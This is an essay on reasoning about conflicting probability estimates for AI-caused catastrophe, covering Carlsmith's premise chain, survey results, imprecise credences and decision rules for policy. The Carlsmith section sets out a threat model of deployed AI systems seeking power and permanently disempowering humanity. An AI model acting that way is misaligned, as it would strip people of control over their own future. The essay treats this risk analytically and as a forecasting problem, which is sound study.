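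The number of steps in a chain can move the implied estimate away from the direct one. A person who is reluctant to go above 0.9 for any step can give catastrophe a probability of at most 0.53 with six steps, 0.35 with ten and 0.12 with twenty. The estimate also depends on whether the chain leads to catastrophe or to a good outcome. If catastrophe required six steps, each with a probability of 0.8, its probability would be 0.26. If a good outcome required six such steps, and any failure meant catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.74. Someone who found both chains equally convincing would have a range from 0.26 to 0.74 before giving a direct estimate.

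### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a well-known chain of this kind in 2021. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the updated version, concerns existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways people did not intend. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

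| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
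| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 5%. When he tried low-end and high-end figures, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six equal premises would each need a probability of about 46% to give 1%, and about 86% to give 40%. Lowering every premise by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising every premise by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 13%. That is an eightfold difference, while the same shifts to six premises at 80% would give less than a fivefold difference. The gap is wider for Carlsmith because some of his premises are at 40%, and ten points is a larger share of 40% than of 80%.

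Carlsmith also reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. This movement reflects how firmly he held the estimate, which Lewis would call its resilience. It does not show that his judgments at any one time conflicted.

Carlsmith also did not give a separate direct estimate to compare with the product. He added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, a step he called "especially unprincipled". In a comment on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that Carlsmith was treating a 5% chance that all six premises are true as about a 5% chance of the catastrophe itself. The premises alone set only a lower limit, as Carlsmith acknowledges in the report. The upper limit stays close to 100% because the premises do not give the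 probability of catastrophe if, say, the incentives are weak. The extra point or two is Carlsmith's estimate for such cases, so much of the precision in his total comes from the judgment he trusted least.

A shortened argument in the report's appendix is closer to a test of coherence. It has three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The short version leaves out the premise about incentives and adds no new requirement, so it covers every scenario in the long version and should be at least as probable. But the long version comes to 5.1%, about half a percentage point higher, which rounding could explain. Carlsmith had tried to make the versions agree and was used to thinking in six premises, so the small gap is only weak evidence that his judgments would have agreed if he had made them separately.

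In May 2022 he added a note putting his overall probability above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, and a change of mind over a year is not a conflict. But the increase would have required some large revisions. To get from 5.1% to 10% by changing one premise, he would have had to raise one of the two 40% figures to about 78%. Raising only the first premise, even to 100%, would not have been enough.

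In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah describes filling in the same premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and getting 3%, then moving to about 4% after deciding that the figure for the fourth premise was too low. Carlsmith accepted that long chains of premises can bias people, but replied in the discussion of the draft report that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. Both concerns are reasons to collect a direct estimate as well as one built from premises.

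### Robins's two estimates

Liam Robins published an estimate in 2025 that comes much closer to the forecaster's situation. Robins assigned probabilities to a list of claims that the debate host Liron Shapira uses, each of which would count against AI doom. The probabilities included 15% for artificial general intelligence not arriving by 2040, 30% for intelligence leading to moral goodness, and 20% for people being able to align superintelligent AI. Together, they implied a p(doom) of 30.63%.

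Before the exercise, Robins had put p(doom) between 1% and 5%, so the implied estimate was at least six times the direct one. Robins then multiplied the implied estimate by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because most superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) were sceptical, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments were behaving as though the risk were manageable. The result was 2.76% by 2040, near the middle of the original range.

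Robins's calculation tends to give a low answer. Robins called the multipliers Bayes factors, which multiply odds, but used them to multiply the probability. Applying them to the odds gives 3.8%. Multiplying the probability also meant that no chain could have produced more than 9%, even one that made doom certain.

Whether Robins was incoherent depends on what the 30.63% meant. If it summarised only the arguments on the list, and the multipliers brought in further evidence, then Robins never held it as a credence. But someone who ends up at 2.76% after considering everything must think that at least one step in the chain is less likely than before. For example, if superforecasters are right to be sceptical, advanced AI may come later or be easier to align. Robins lowered the total without changing the probabilities of the steps. If the published numbers are read as final credences, they conflict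 and give a range from about 3% to 31%.

A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, Robins raised the chain's result to 42.22% and the adjusted estimate to 17.42%. Most of the increase in the adjusted estimate came from discounting the chain less heavily. The follow-up also restates the 2025 figures as about 37.5% and 3.38%, which leaves the ratio between them at about eleven to one. In the new estimate, the ratio is 2.4 to one. The gap in percentage points barely narrowed, from 28 on the original figures to 25. Anyone describing how wide a range is therefore has to specify whether they mean a difference or a ratio.

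The widths so far have quite different origins:

| Case | Lowest | Highest | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's two estimates | 10% | 40% | Invented example |
| Six steps at 0.8, each moved by 0.1 | 12% | 53% | Calculated for illustration |
| Carlsmith, low-end and high-end premises | 1% | 40% | His test of different inputs |
| Carlsmith, short and long chains | 4.6% | 5.1% | One person's answers, which he had tried to reconcile |
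| Robins, 2025 | 2.8% | 31% | One person's total after and before adjustment |
| Robins, a year later | 17% | 42% | One person's total after and before adjustment |

Only Carlsmith's two chains and Robins's estimates allow a comparison between judgments made by the same person. Two people are far too few to show what is typical, and these two may be unusual because they chose to publish their reasoning in detail.

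### How the wording changes the answer

Experiments with question wording suggest that direct estimates can be very unstable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, which began in 2022, members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 when they answered in percentages. In a test of another format, people answered as "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

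The median dropped by a factor of 1.5 million. The test introduced the odds and the examples together, so it does not show which had more effect. The two medians also do not show how far one person's answers would differ. The institute would need to pair each respondent's percentage with their own odds to measure that. Anyone who sincerely gave both median answers would have a range from almost 0 to 0.05, which is a small difference but a very large ratio.

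The research group AI Impacts also got a puzzling result in its 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The median probability was 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but 10% that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so a single person who gave both answers would be incoherent. But AI Impacts asked the two questions of different random groups, so every respondent could have been coherent.

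### What recent surveys leave out

In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of people who work on existential risk answered a survey. Their median probability for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Their median estimate of the year by which artificial general intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. These answers include two of the three judgments that produced the forecaster's conflict, but not the probability of catastrophe if such AI arrives.

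That answer would make the check easy. An attendee who was nearly certain of artificial general intelligence by 2100, and thought catastrophe impossible without it, should give almost the same probability of catastrophe conditional on it as unconditionally. If such an attendee gave an unconditional probability of 25% and a conditional one of 50%, the conflict would be about as large as the forecaster's.

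The Forecasting Research Institute has come closer to collecting a full set. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, conditional on the answers to nearer-term questions, and the institute used their estimates to identify the most informative questions. The same kind of data could measure how much a forecaster's credences conflict, because the forecaster's overall probability of extinction should equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each answer to the nearer-term question.

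The width of the range for a typical expert is therefore unknown. A study could measure it by asking the same people for the probability of each step and the total probability on different days, in random order, and without showing them their earlier answers. It would also need to repeat some questions word for word to measure how much each person's answers vary. If someone's direct estimate moved from 0.1 to 0.2 when the same question was repeated, a gap of 0.1 between their direct estimate and the one implied by their steps would be no larger than that ordinary variation.

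### Consistency checks on language models

Language models make this kind of study easier, because a researcher can put each question to a model in a fresh session, where it has no access to its earlier answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a check on the forecaster's three kinds of judgment: the probability of one event, the probability of a second event given the first, and the probability of both. An imaginary trader looks for coherent probabilities whose total score would beat that of the model's answers by the same amount whatever happens. A larger guaranteed gain means the answers are more incoherent.

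The check works just as well on a person. Let a be the forecaster's probability for advanced AI, c her probability of catastrophe if it arrives, and d her direct estimate. The trader first calculates

A = (1 − a) / (a(1 − c)) and B = (1 − c)(1 − d) / (cd)

and then gives catastrophe a probability of

1 / (1 + √(B(A + 1)))

For her credences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, A is 0.5 and B is 9. The trader's probabilities are 0.74 for advanced AI, 0.29 for catastrophe if it arrives, and 0.21 for catastrophe overall. Under a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the trader beats her by 0.135 in every outcome. If her direct estimate had been 0.35 instead of 0.1, its gap from the 0.4 implied by her other two credences would have been one-sixth as large, but the trader's guaranteed gain would have been only 0.003, about one-fiftieth as large. Small inconsistencies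 therefore barely affect the measure.

The trader's 0.21 is another single-number summary of her judgments, and it falls inside her range. The gain of 0.135 measures how badly her judgments conflict, but we can't tell from it which of them is mistaken or what else she could coherently believe. A low score for a language model would describe that model's answers, not its users' judgments.

### What narrows a range

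When a range is wide because someone has said too little, even vague additions can help. In the football example from Walley and colleagues, ties on points left team X's chance of winning the tournament between 0.325 and 0.53. Only five sets of results left X's fate open in this way, and the person then gave a rough range for X's chance in each:

| Results | Probability of these results | X's chance of winning the tournament | Width that remains |
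|---|---|---|---|
| X loses to Y and beats Z, Z beats Y | 0.04 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.016 |
| All three matches are draws | 0.035 | 0 to 1 | 0.035 |
| X and Y draw, both beat Z | 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.035 |
| X beats Y and loses to Z, Y beats Z | 0.04 | 0.4 to 0.65 | 0.010 |
| X beats Y and draws with Z, Z beats Y | 0.02 | 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.003 |

The new range is 0.3955 to 0.4945, less than half as wide. Each remaining width is the probability of the results times the width of the range for X. The person had no idea what would happen after three draws, but three draws were unlikely, so this added little to the total width.

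The same method works for AI risk when the judgments are coherent. If the forecaster gives only her 0.8 probability for advanced AI, her p(doom) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. If she also put the probability of catastrophe given such AI between 0.1 and 0.3, her range would shrink to 0.08 to 0.24.

An extra judgment can also create a conflict. Walley and colleagues suppose the person gives X a 0.5 chance of winning the tournament if X finishes level at the top and Z beats Y. Only the results in the first and last rows of the table fit that description, and the person has already given X at least a 0.6 chance in both. No probability function can satisfy all three judgments. In such cases, asking more questions makes the person's opinion harder to represent, but it also reveals a problem that was already there.

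The forecaster's range is wide because her judgments conflict, so to narrow it she needs a reason to revise one judgment before another. Track records may supply one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Subject experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests, and superforecasters had given only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. A forecaster who shared the participants' outlook has a reason not to cut her estimate for advanced AI to 0.2.

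By itself, this leaves the forecaster's range at 0.1 to 0.4, so she also has to limit her conditional estimate. Suppose that, on reflection, she is firm that the probability of advanced AI by 2100 is at least 0.7 and that the probability of catastrophe given advanced AI is at least 0.25. These limits are looser than her original estimates of 0.8 and 0.5, but they raise the bottom of her range from 0.1 to 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. She has to be more confident in both limits than in her direct estimate. Otherwise, they only add two more judgments to the conflict.

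Waiting for events may help less than one would hope. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptical and concerned forecasters, resolving one of the most important short-term questions was expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. A person might have more success narrowing the gap between her own conflicting credences, since she can at least look for the mistake in her reasoning.

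### Why ignorance does not justify a range from 0 to 1

A forecaster who withdraws all her judgments seems to be left with the widest range possible. Several defenders of credal sets accept this for someone with no relevant evidence. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that they are wrong, using two urns. You know that one contains only green marbles, and you know nothing about the colours in the other:

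1. You should be certain, or very nearly certain, that a marble from the first urn will be green.
2. You should be nowhere near certain that a marble from the mystery urn will be green.
3. So you should be more confident of green from the first urn than from the mystery urn.
4. If a set of probability functions represents your opinion, you are more confident of one thing than another only when every function in the set agrees.
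5. So no function in your set can give green from the mystery urn a probability of 1, and your range cannot run all the way from 0 to 1.

A defender might leave out the end points and allow every value strictly between them. Rinard answers with a third urn of a million marbles, all but one of them green. You should be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the mystery urn, so your values for the mystery urn must all be below 0.999999.

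Another defence is that without evidence you have no grounds to exclude any value. Rinard replies that without evidence you should be uncertain, and being uncertain already excludes values close to 1. A defender can also point out that, for all you know, the mystery urn is entirely green, so the objective chance of green might be 1. But you can exclude 1 as your credence without excluding it as the chance. For example, if a fair coin decides whether you draw from an all-blue urn or an all-red one, your credence in blue should be 0.5, even though you know the chance will be either 0 or 1 once the coin has landed.

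The defender's most promising reply is to reject step 4. Rinard claims only that the argument works on the supervaluationist reading, which van Fraassen and others accept, and leaves open whether a different reading could save the full range. Anyone who rejects step 4 has to explain what makes a person more confident of one thing than another when the functions in her set disagree.

The same argument applies to AI. If catastrophe by 2100 requires advanced AI, but advanced AI could arrive without catastrophe, a person should be more confident that advanced AI will arrive than that catastrophe will occur. So even someone who knows nothing else about the subject should not give both claims a range from 0 to 1. Schoenfield independently developed a similar argument from entailment.

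The full range also makes learning impossible in some cases. Suppose an urn is either all green or one-tenth green, and your probability for "all green" can be anything from 0 to 1. Each green marble you draw and replace multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten. But however many you draw, some functions in your set started low enough to still be near 0, so your range never changes. Rinard points out that it would be the same even after four billion green marbles in a row.

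Trimming the ends of the range slightly fixes this. Rinard suggests 0.00001 to 0.99999 as one accurate description of a suitable attitude to the mystery urn. If you started with that range for "all green", seven green marbles would raise the bottom of it to 0.99. So Rinard's objection does not require ignorant people to report narrow ranges, and it does not affect the forecaster's range of 0.1 to 0.4. Evidence ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not would move her range to about 0.53 to 0.87, though evidence about AI is rarely as easy to interpret as a green marble.

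Like Lyon, Rinard thinks any exact end point looks arbitrary. Rinard proposes a more modest reading, on which people who report a range claim only that the values outside it are definitely not their credence, and claim nothing about each value inside. Several ranges can then describe the same opinion accurately. The forecaster could hardly insist that 0.41 is definitely wrong when she would accept 0.4, so she might prefer to report 0.05 to 0.5. Anyone comparing the widths of different people's ranges would first have to check that they all used the same reading.

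## Which decisions a range can settle

A government can sometimes act on a p(doom) of 0.1 to 0.4 without deciding which value to use. Suppose an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 would be a loss of 100 units, and a policy costing k units would halve its probability. If the probability without the policy is p, the expected loss is 100p without the policy and 50p + k with it, so the policy is worth adopting when p is greater than k/50.

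| Cost of the policy | Worth adopting if p(doom) is above | Result for the range 0.1 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | Adopt it |
| 10 | 0.2 | Adopt it at 0.4 but not at 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.5 | Do not adopt it |

Every function in the forecaster's set favours the policy if it costs less than 5, and none does if it costs more than 20. The width of her range therefore affects the decision only at costs in between.

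To get these answers, the government has to compare the options under one probability function at a time. When the policy costs 3, the expected cost of doing nothing runs from 10 to 40, and that of the policy runs from 8 to 23. The policy is better by at least 2 units under every function in the set, but the overlapping ranges alone don't show this. Interval dominance, one of the rules that Troffaes (2018) compares in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, therefore leaves the choice open. It prefers an option only if its worst expected result is better than the best expected result of the other.

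### Four rules for the costs in between

When the policy costs 10, the functions disagree:

| Option | Expected cost if p(doom) is 0.1 | Expected cost if p(doom) is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 40 |
| Adopt the policy | 15 | 30 |

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

- E-admissibility, Levi's rule, permits an option if it is the best one under at least one function in the set. Doing nothing is best at 0.1 and the policy is best at 0.4, so the government may do either.
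- Maximality, which Walley discusses, permits an option unless some other option is better under every function. Neither option is better throughout, so again the government may do either.
- Gamma-maximin picks the option with the best worst-case expected result. The worst case is 40 for doing nothing and 30 for the policy, so the government should adopt the policy.
- Minimax regret looks at how much more an option costs than the best option under the same function, and picks the one for which this excess is never very large. Doing nothing can cost 10 too much and the policy can cost 5 too much, so the government should adopt the policy.

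*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) measures regret against the option that turns out best in hindsight. By this measure, the government regrets doing nothing if the policy would have prevented a catastrophe, and regrets adopting the policy if it made no difference. The largest expected regret is 18 for doing nothing and 9.5 for adopting the policy, so the government should still adopt it.

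### A weaker measure

E-admissibility and maximality always permit the same options when there are only two to choose from, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose the government could also take a weaker measure that costs 5 and cuts the probability of catastrophe, p, by a fifth. Its expected cost is 80p + 5, which is 13 when p is 0.1 and 37 when p is 0.4.

Doing nothing has a lower expected loss than the weaker measure if p is below 0.25, and the full policy has a lower expected loss than the weaker measure if p is above about 0.17. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so the weaker measure is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. But maximality permits it, because neither alternative has a lower expected loss across the whole range. The full policy is still the choice under gamma-maximin and minimax regret.

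Troffaes gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility, namely that people can choose at random. If the government adopted the full policy with probability 0.4 and otherwise did nothing, its expected cost would be 80p + 4, which is 1 unit less than that of the weaker measure under every probability function. Few governments would choose AI policy at random, but the comparison shows that the weaker measure is poor value.

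A cautious rule can even choose an option that E-admissibility excludes. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example in which an event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. You can take a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, or a guaranteed 0.4. Gamma-maximin picks the guaranteed 0.4, because either bet might have an expected value of only 0.25. E-admissibility excludes it, because one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5 whatever the probability is.

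If the weaker measure cost 3 instead of 5, it would be the best option for any p between 0.15 and about 0.23. E-admissibility would then permit it if the forecaster's set contained every value from 0.1 to 0.4, but not if it contained only 0.1 and 0.4. Adding the values in between doesn't change her lower and upper probabilities, but it can change which policies are permissible.

### How cautious each rule is

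The rules differ in how much they would let the government pay to halve the probability of catastrophe:

| Rule | Highest cost at which the government should adopt the policy |
|---|---|
| E-admissibility or maximality | 5, with either choice permissible from 5 to 20 |
| Gamma-maximin | 20 |
| Minimax regret, function by function | 12.5 |
| Minimax regret, in hindsight | 17.4 |
| A single credence of 0.25 | 12.5 |

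Under gamma-maximin, only the worst case matters. Here, that means using the forecaster's highest p(doom), 0.4, so the decision depends heavily on that one judgment. If an analyst included her heated remark that p(doom) was 0.9, the government would pay up to 45 for the policy instead of 20.

The function-by-function version of minimax regret treats spending too much on safety as being as bad as losing the same amount by doing too little. For this choice, it gives the same answer as the midpoint of her range. Its weakness is that regret depends on which options are available, as Halpern and Leung point out. Suppose the government could also speed up AI development, which would bring a gain of 9 and raise the probability of catastrophe by a quarter. The largest regret would be 10 for doing nothing, 11.5 for the policy that costs 10, and 11 for speeding up. Under this rule, adding the new option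 changes the government's choice from adopting the policy to doing nothing, even though the government does not take the new option.

Neither E-admissibility nor maximality depends on how cautious the decision-maker is. Levi treats E-admissibility as a first step, after which people can choose among the remaining options on other grounds, such as security against bad results. A government that followed this approach would drop the weaker measure that costs 5 and then, if it cared most about the worst case, adopt the full policy.

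Halpern and Leung propose giving each function a weight and multiplying its regrets by that weight. The forecaster could use this method if she took one repair less seriously than another but could not assign probabilities to them. If the government uses only her repairs, it should still adopt the policy at a cost of 10 unless the weight on 0.4 is less than about half the weight on 0.1.

Governments should probably check whether all the functions agree before they use one of the cautious rules. Troffaes notes that Gamma-maximin usually selects a single option even when someone is completely ignorant, so its answer alone does not show whether the forecaster's judgments determined the choice or the government's caution did.

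### Elga's two bets

Rules that permit either choice can cause trouble when one choice follows another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues from this that perfectly rational people never have ranges of credences. The argument works with the forecaster's range if someone offers her two bets on catastrophe by 2100, one straight after the other:

- The first bet gains 8 if the catastrophe happens and loses 2 if it does not.
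- The second bet loses 7 if the catastrophe happens and gains 3 if it does not.

The payoffs have to be in something she would still value after a catastrophe. At a credence of 0.1, the first bet has an expected value of −1 and the second 2. At 0.4, the first has an expected value of 2 and the second −1. E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit her to refuse each bet considered alone. But if she refuses both, she gets nothing, whereas accepting both would have gained her 1 for certain.

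Nobody with a single credence would refuse both bets. Anyone whose credence is above 0.2 wants the first, and anyone whose credence is below 0.3 wants the second. Elga argues as follows:

1. Suppose a perfectly rational person knows that both bets are coming, cares only about the payoffs, and will not change her opinion about the catastrophe in between. She will accept at least one bet.
2. If her credence is a range, she needs a rule for basing choices on it.
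3. Permissive rules such as E-admissibility let her refuse both bets.
4. Strict rules, such as betting on the midpoint of the range, avoid this but give her an exact price for every bet. If her evidence is too vague to justify an exact credence, it is too vague to justify exact prices.
5. Other rules connect the second choice to the first. They require her to change her opinion without new evidence, or to treat the same bet differently because of what she did earlier.
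6. No other kind of rule seems promising, so perfectly rational people do not have ranges of credences.

Step 5 covers several proposals. On one, refusing the first bet narrows her range to 0.1 to 0.2, so she then wants the second. But she would then become more confident of avoiding catastrophe merely because she had turned down a bet. On another, she plans to accept the second bet when she refuses the first, and has to keep to the plan. Elga replies that she would have been free to refuse the second bet if nobody had offered her the first. Its payoffs and her opinion are the same either way, so it is hard to see why she may not refuse it now.

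### Replies to Elga

One reply is that a cautious forecaster who looks ahead will take both bets. If she uses Gamma-maximin and has accepted the first bet, she will accept the second, because a certain gain of 1 is better than a possible expected loss of 1. If she has refused the first, she will also refuse the second, because taking it alone could have an expected value of −1. At the start, she is therefore choosing between a certain gain of 1 and no gain or loss, so she accepts both bets.

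Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that this rule escapes the argument, but adds that it has the strange consequence of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen because learning something may widen a range and make the worst case worse.

Three philosophers have proposed rules that assess a series of choices together. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, explains how each one deals with the bets:

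- Sarah Moss thinks that a person acts on one function from her set at a time and rarely switches. If the forecaster acts on the same function throughout, she will accept at least one bet.
- Rinard thinks it is indeterminate whether the forecaster may refuse the first bet, and likewise for the second. But no function supports refusing both, so she definitely may not do that.
- Rohan Sud thinks that she should not begin a series of choices that could become one that no function supports. She should therefore accept the first bet.

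Bradley argues that these rules fail with Ellsberg's urn, where you know the chance of drawing red is 1/3 but don't know the chance of drawing black. You first choose between betting on red and betting on black. After the ball goes back in, you choose between betting against black and betting against red on a second draw. Many people prefer to bet on red and then against red, because they know their chances of winning are 1/3 and 2/3.

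No single function supports both preferences, because the first requires black to have a probability below 1/3 and the second requires a probability above 1/3. The three rules therefore cannot justify this pair of preferences, although justifying them is one of the usual reasons for using sets of probability functions. This objection is weaker against the forecaster, who reports a range because her judgments conflict. She could adopt one of the three rules and give up the usual preferences about the urn.

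Others reject Elga's first step. According to Elga, Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets, because she need not use the same probability function in both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend rules that permit refusing both. It adds that an argument like Elga's would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong.

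Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga supports the first step only by asking readers to imagine someone who refuses both bets. Chandler proves that at least one well-known rule for ranges satisfies a slightly weaker version of that step, though the most permissive rules do not. I find it hard to see refusing both bets as fully rational when the person knows both are coming, so the replies that keep the first step seem better to me.

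Either way, the forecaster can avoid the loss by considering the bets together. She then has four options:

| Choice | Expected gain | Best if p(doom) is |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the first bet | 10p − 2 | Above 0.3 |
| Accept both bets | 1 | From 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Accept only the second bet | 3 − 10p | Below 0.2 |
| Refuse both bets | 0 | Never |

Accepting both is better than refusing both under every function, so even maximality rules out refusing both. Governments that rely on her range should likewise compare combinations of policies when they expect to make several decisions.

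Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people. The forecaster is not perfectly rational, because her original judgments would lead her to accept bets that are certain to lose 0.3. If Elga is right, she should eventually settle on a single credence, but until then her range can still describe what she thinks.

### Whether a p(doom) above 1% is enough

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, an online forum post, argues that nobody needs an exact number. If p(doom) for this century is above 1%, AI is the largest existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other threats each seem to be below 1%. The post also asks whether people should reject any project at a p(doom) of 1–10% but support it at 90–99%, or the reverse.

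The first claim works for the forecaster because her whole range is far above 1%. If the post is right about the other risks, she can rank AI first without resolving her conflict. The second claim is less convincing once policies have large costs. A p(doom) of 1% would justify a cost of at most 0.5 units to halve the probability of catastrophe, while 10% would justify 5 and 40% would justify 20. The policy that costs 10 fits the post's request, since it is not worth adopting at 1–10% but clearly is at 90–99%.

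A defender of the post could say that 100 units is far too low a figure for the loss from an existential catastrophe. If the loss would be 100,000 units and the policy still costs 10, the policy is worth adopting at any p(doom) above 0.02%, so the exact p(doom) hardly matters.

But this reply fails when a policy reduces one existential risk by increasing another. Suppose delaying advanced AI would halve p(doom) but add 0.1 to the probability of an equally bad catastrophe, perhaps because a hostile state would gain permanent control over everyone else. However bad the two catastrophes are, the delay is worthwhile only if p(doom) is above 0.2. The government should therefore delay if p(doom) is 0.4 but not if it is 0.1.

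A commenter on the post who works on setting priorities makes a similar point. They say credible estimates would help determine budgets, how long to delay AI for safety testing, and whether racing to build advanced AI does more harm than good. They would prefer such estimates to billions of dollars for reducing risk.

Cutting p(doom) from 99% to 90% raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 10%, which increases the expected value of the future tenfold. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises that chance only from 90% to 99%, or by a tenth, although another comment says that both cuts give a tenfold increase. Still, both lower p(doom) by nine percentage points, so each would be worth 9 units in the policy example. If a government knows how many percentage points a project would take off p(doom), it does not need to know p(doom) itself, but it does when the project removes a fraction of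 the risk, as the halving policy does.

### When a range leaves almost everything open

The opposite worry is that ranges give people too little guidance. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and very hard to assess. If we combine this with maximality, we may be unable to defend many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that fits a focus on the long-term future.

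The policy example avoids this problem by assuming that everyone knows the policy halves the probability of catastrophe. The effect of a pause in AI development is much less certain. It might give safety researchers time to catch up, or give an advantage to developers who ignore it. Suppose the functions in the forecaster's set also differ on this, so that a pause multiplies p(doom) by anything from 0.5 to 1.2. At a cost of 3 units, the pause saves 17 units in the best case and loses 11 in the worst, both when p(doom) is 0.4.

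Even if the pause cost nothing, the question would not be settled, because the pause might raise the probability of catastrophe and would still be worse than not pausing under some probability functions. Narrowing p(doom) to exactly 0.4 would not settle it either. The forecaster's conflict about p(doom) is therefore a smaller obstacle here than her uncertainty about what a pause would do.

Gamma-maximin now favours doing nothing, because the worst case is 40 without the pause and 51 with it. Minimax regret favours the pause, because its largest regret is 11, compared with 17 for doing nothing. Caution can mean acting against AI risk when the effects of the action are well understood, or not acting when the action might backfire.

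One response is to estimate the effects anyway and choose the option with the best expected result. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) notes that Hilary Greaves called this the "sceptical response" and allowed that it might be correct. Mogensen thinks it may be naive to summarise such deep uncertainty in one number. Lewis prefers to treat the uncertainty as fragility, the opposite of resilience. Choosing by expected result would give the government an answer, but that answer might depend on a number that the forecaster had little reason to prefer to the alternatives.

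A government can also accept that the expected consequences do not settle the choice, and decide for other reasons. It might prefer a pause that it could easily reverse, or avoid restrictions that it could not justify to the people they affect. These reasons are less arbitrary than an invented estimate, but they do not show that the pause has better expected consequences, and people disagree about them too.

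The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that ranges leave people unable to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this misses the point, because ranges are used partly to represent options that people cannot compare. I agree that a range is more honest than a made-up number in such cases. But if most policies were like the pause, the worry would be serious, because a forecaster's range would then give governments very little help.

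### Which judgment to study first

When a range leaves a decision open, comparing the repairs behind it can show which judgment is worth studying. The forecaster's three repairs lead to different recommendations on two policies that would each halve the probability of catastrophe. The first policy costs 10 whatever happens, and the second costs 10 only if advanced AI arrives by 2100, perhaps because it takes effect only then.

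| Judgment she gives up | Policy that always costs 10 | Policy that costs 10 only if advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The direct estimate | Adopt | Adopt |
| The conditional estimate | Do not adopt | Do not adopt |
| The estimate for advanced AI | Do not adopt | Adopt |

For the first policy, she needs to find out whether her direct estimate of 0.1 is the mistake. If it is not, the other two repairs give the same advice, so she does not have to choose between them. For the second policy, she should study her conditional estimate of 0.5. That policy is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe given advanced AI is above 0.2, so the advice depends on whether that probability is 0.5 or 0.125.

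She could not have worked this out from the range of 0.1 to 0.4 alone, because the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 under both of the last two repairs. Someone who reported 0.25 and said that it could easily move by 0.15 would know that further thought might reverse the decision on the first policy, but would not know which judgment to think about.

She can also estimate how much the study is worth. Suppose it would lead her to settle on either 0.1 or 0.4, and the government would otherwise adopt the first policy. The study would save the government 5 units if she settles on 0.1, because it would not adopt the policy, and nothing if she settles on 0.4. So the study is not worthwhile for this decision if it costs more than 5 units, including any losses from delay. If the government would otherwise do nothing, the limit is 10 units.

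If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance she will settle on 0.4, the study is worth about 3.3 units, whichever option the government would choose without it. If the policy cost 3 or 25, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because all three repairs already lead to the same choice.

She may not have to resolve the conflict completely. The firm lower limits of 0.7 for advanced AI and 0.25 for catastrophe given such AI raised the bottom of her range to 0.175. Halving the risk would therefore be worth any cost below 8.75, up from 5, under every function in her set. That still doesn't settle whether to adopt the policy that costs 10. If she could raise the second limit from 0.25 to 0.3, however, the bottom of her range would be 0.21, and the policy would be worth its cost under every function.
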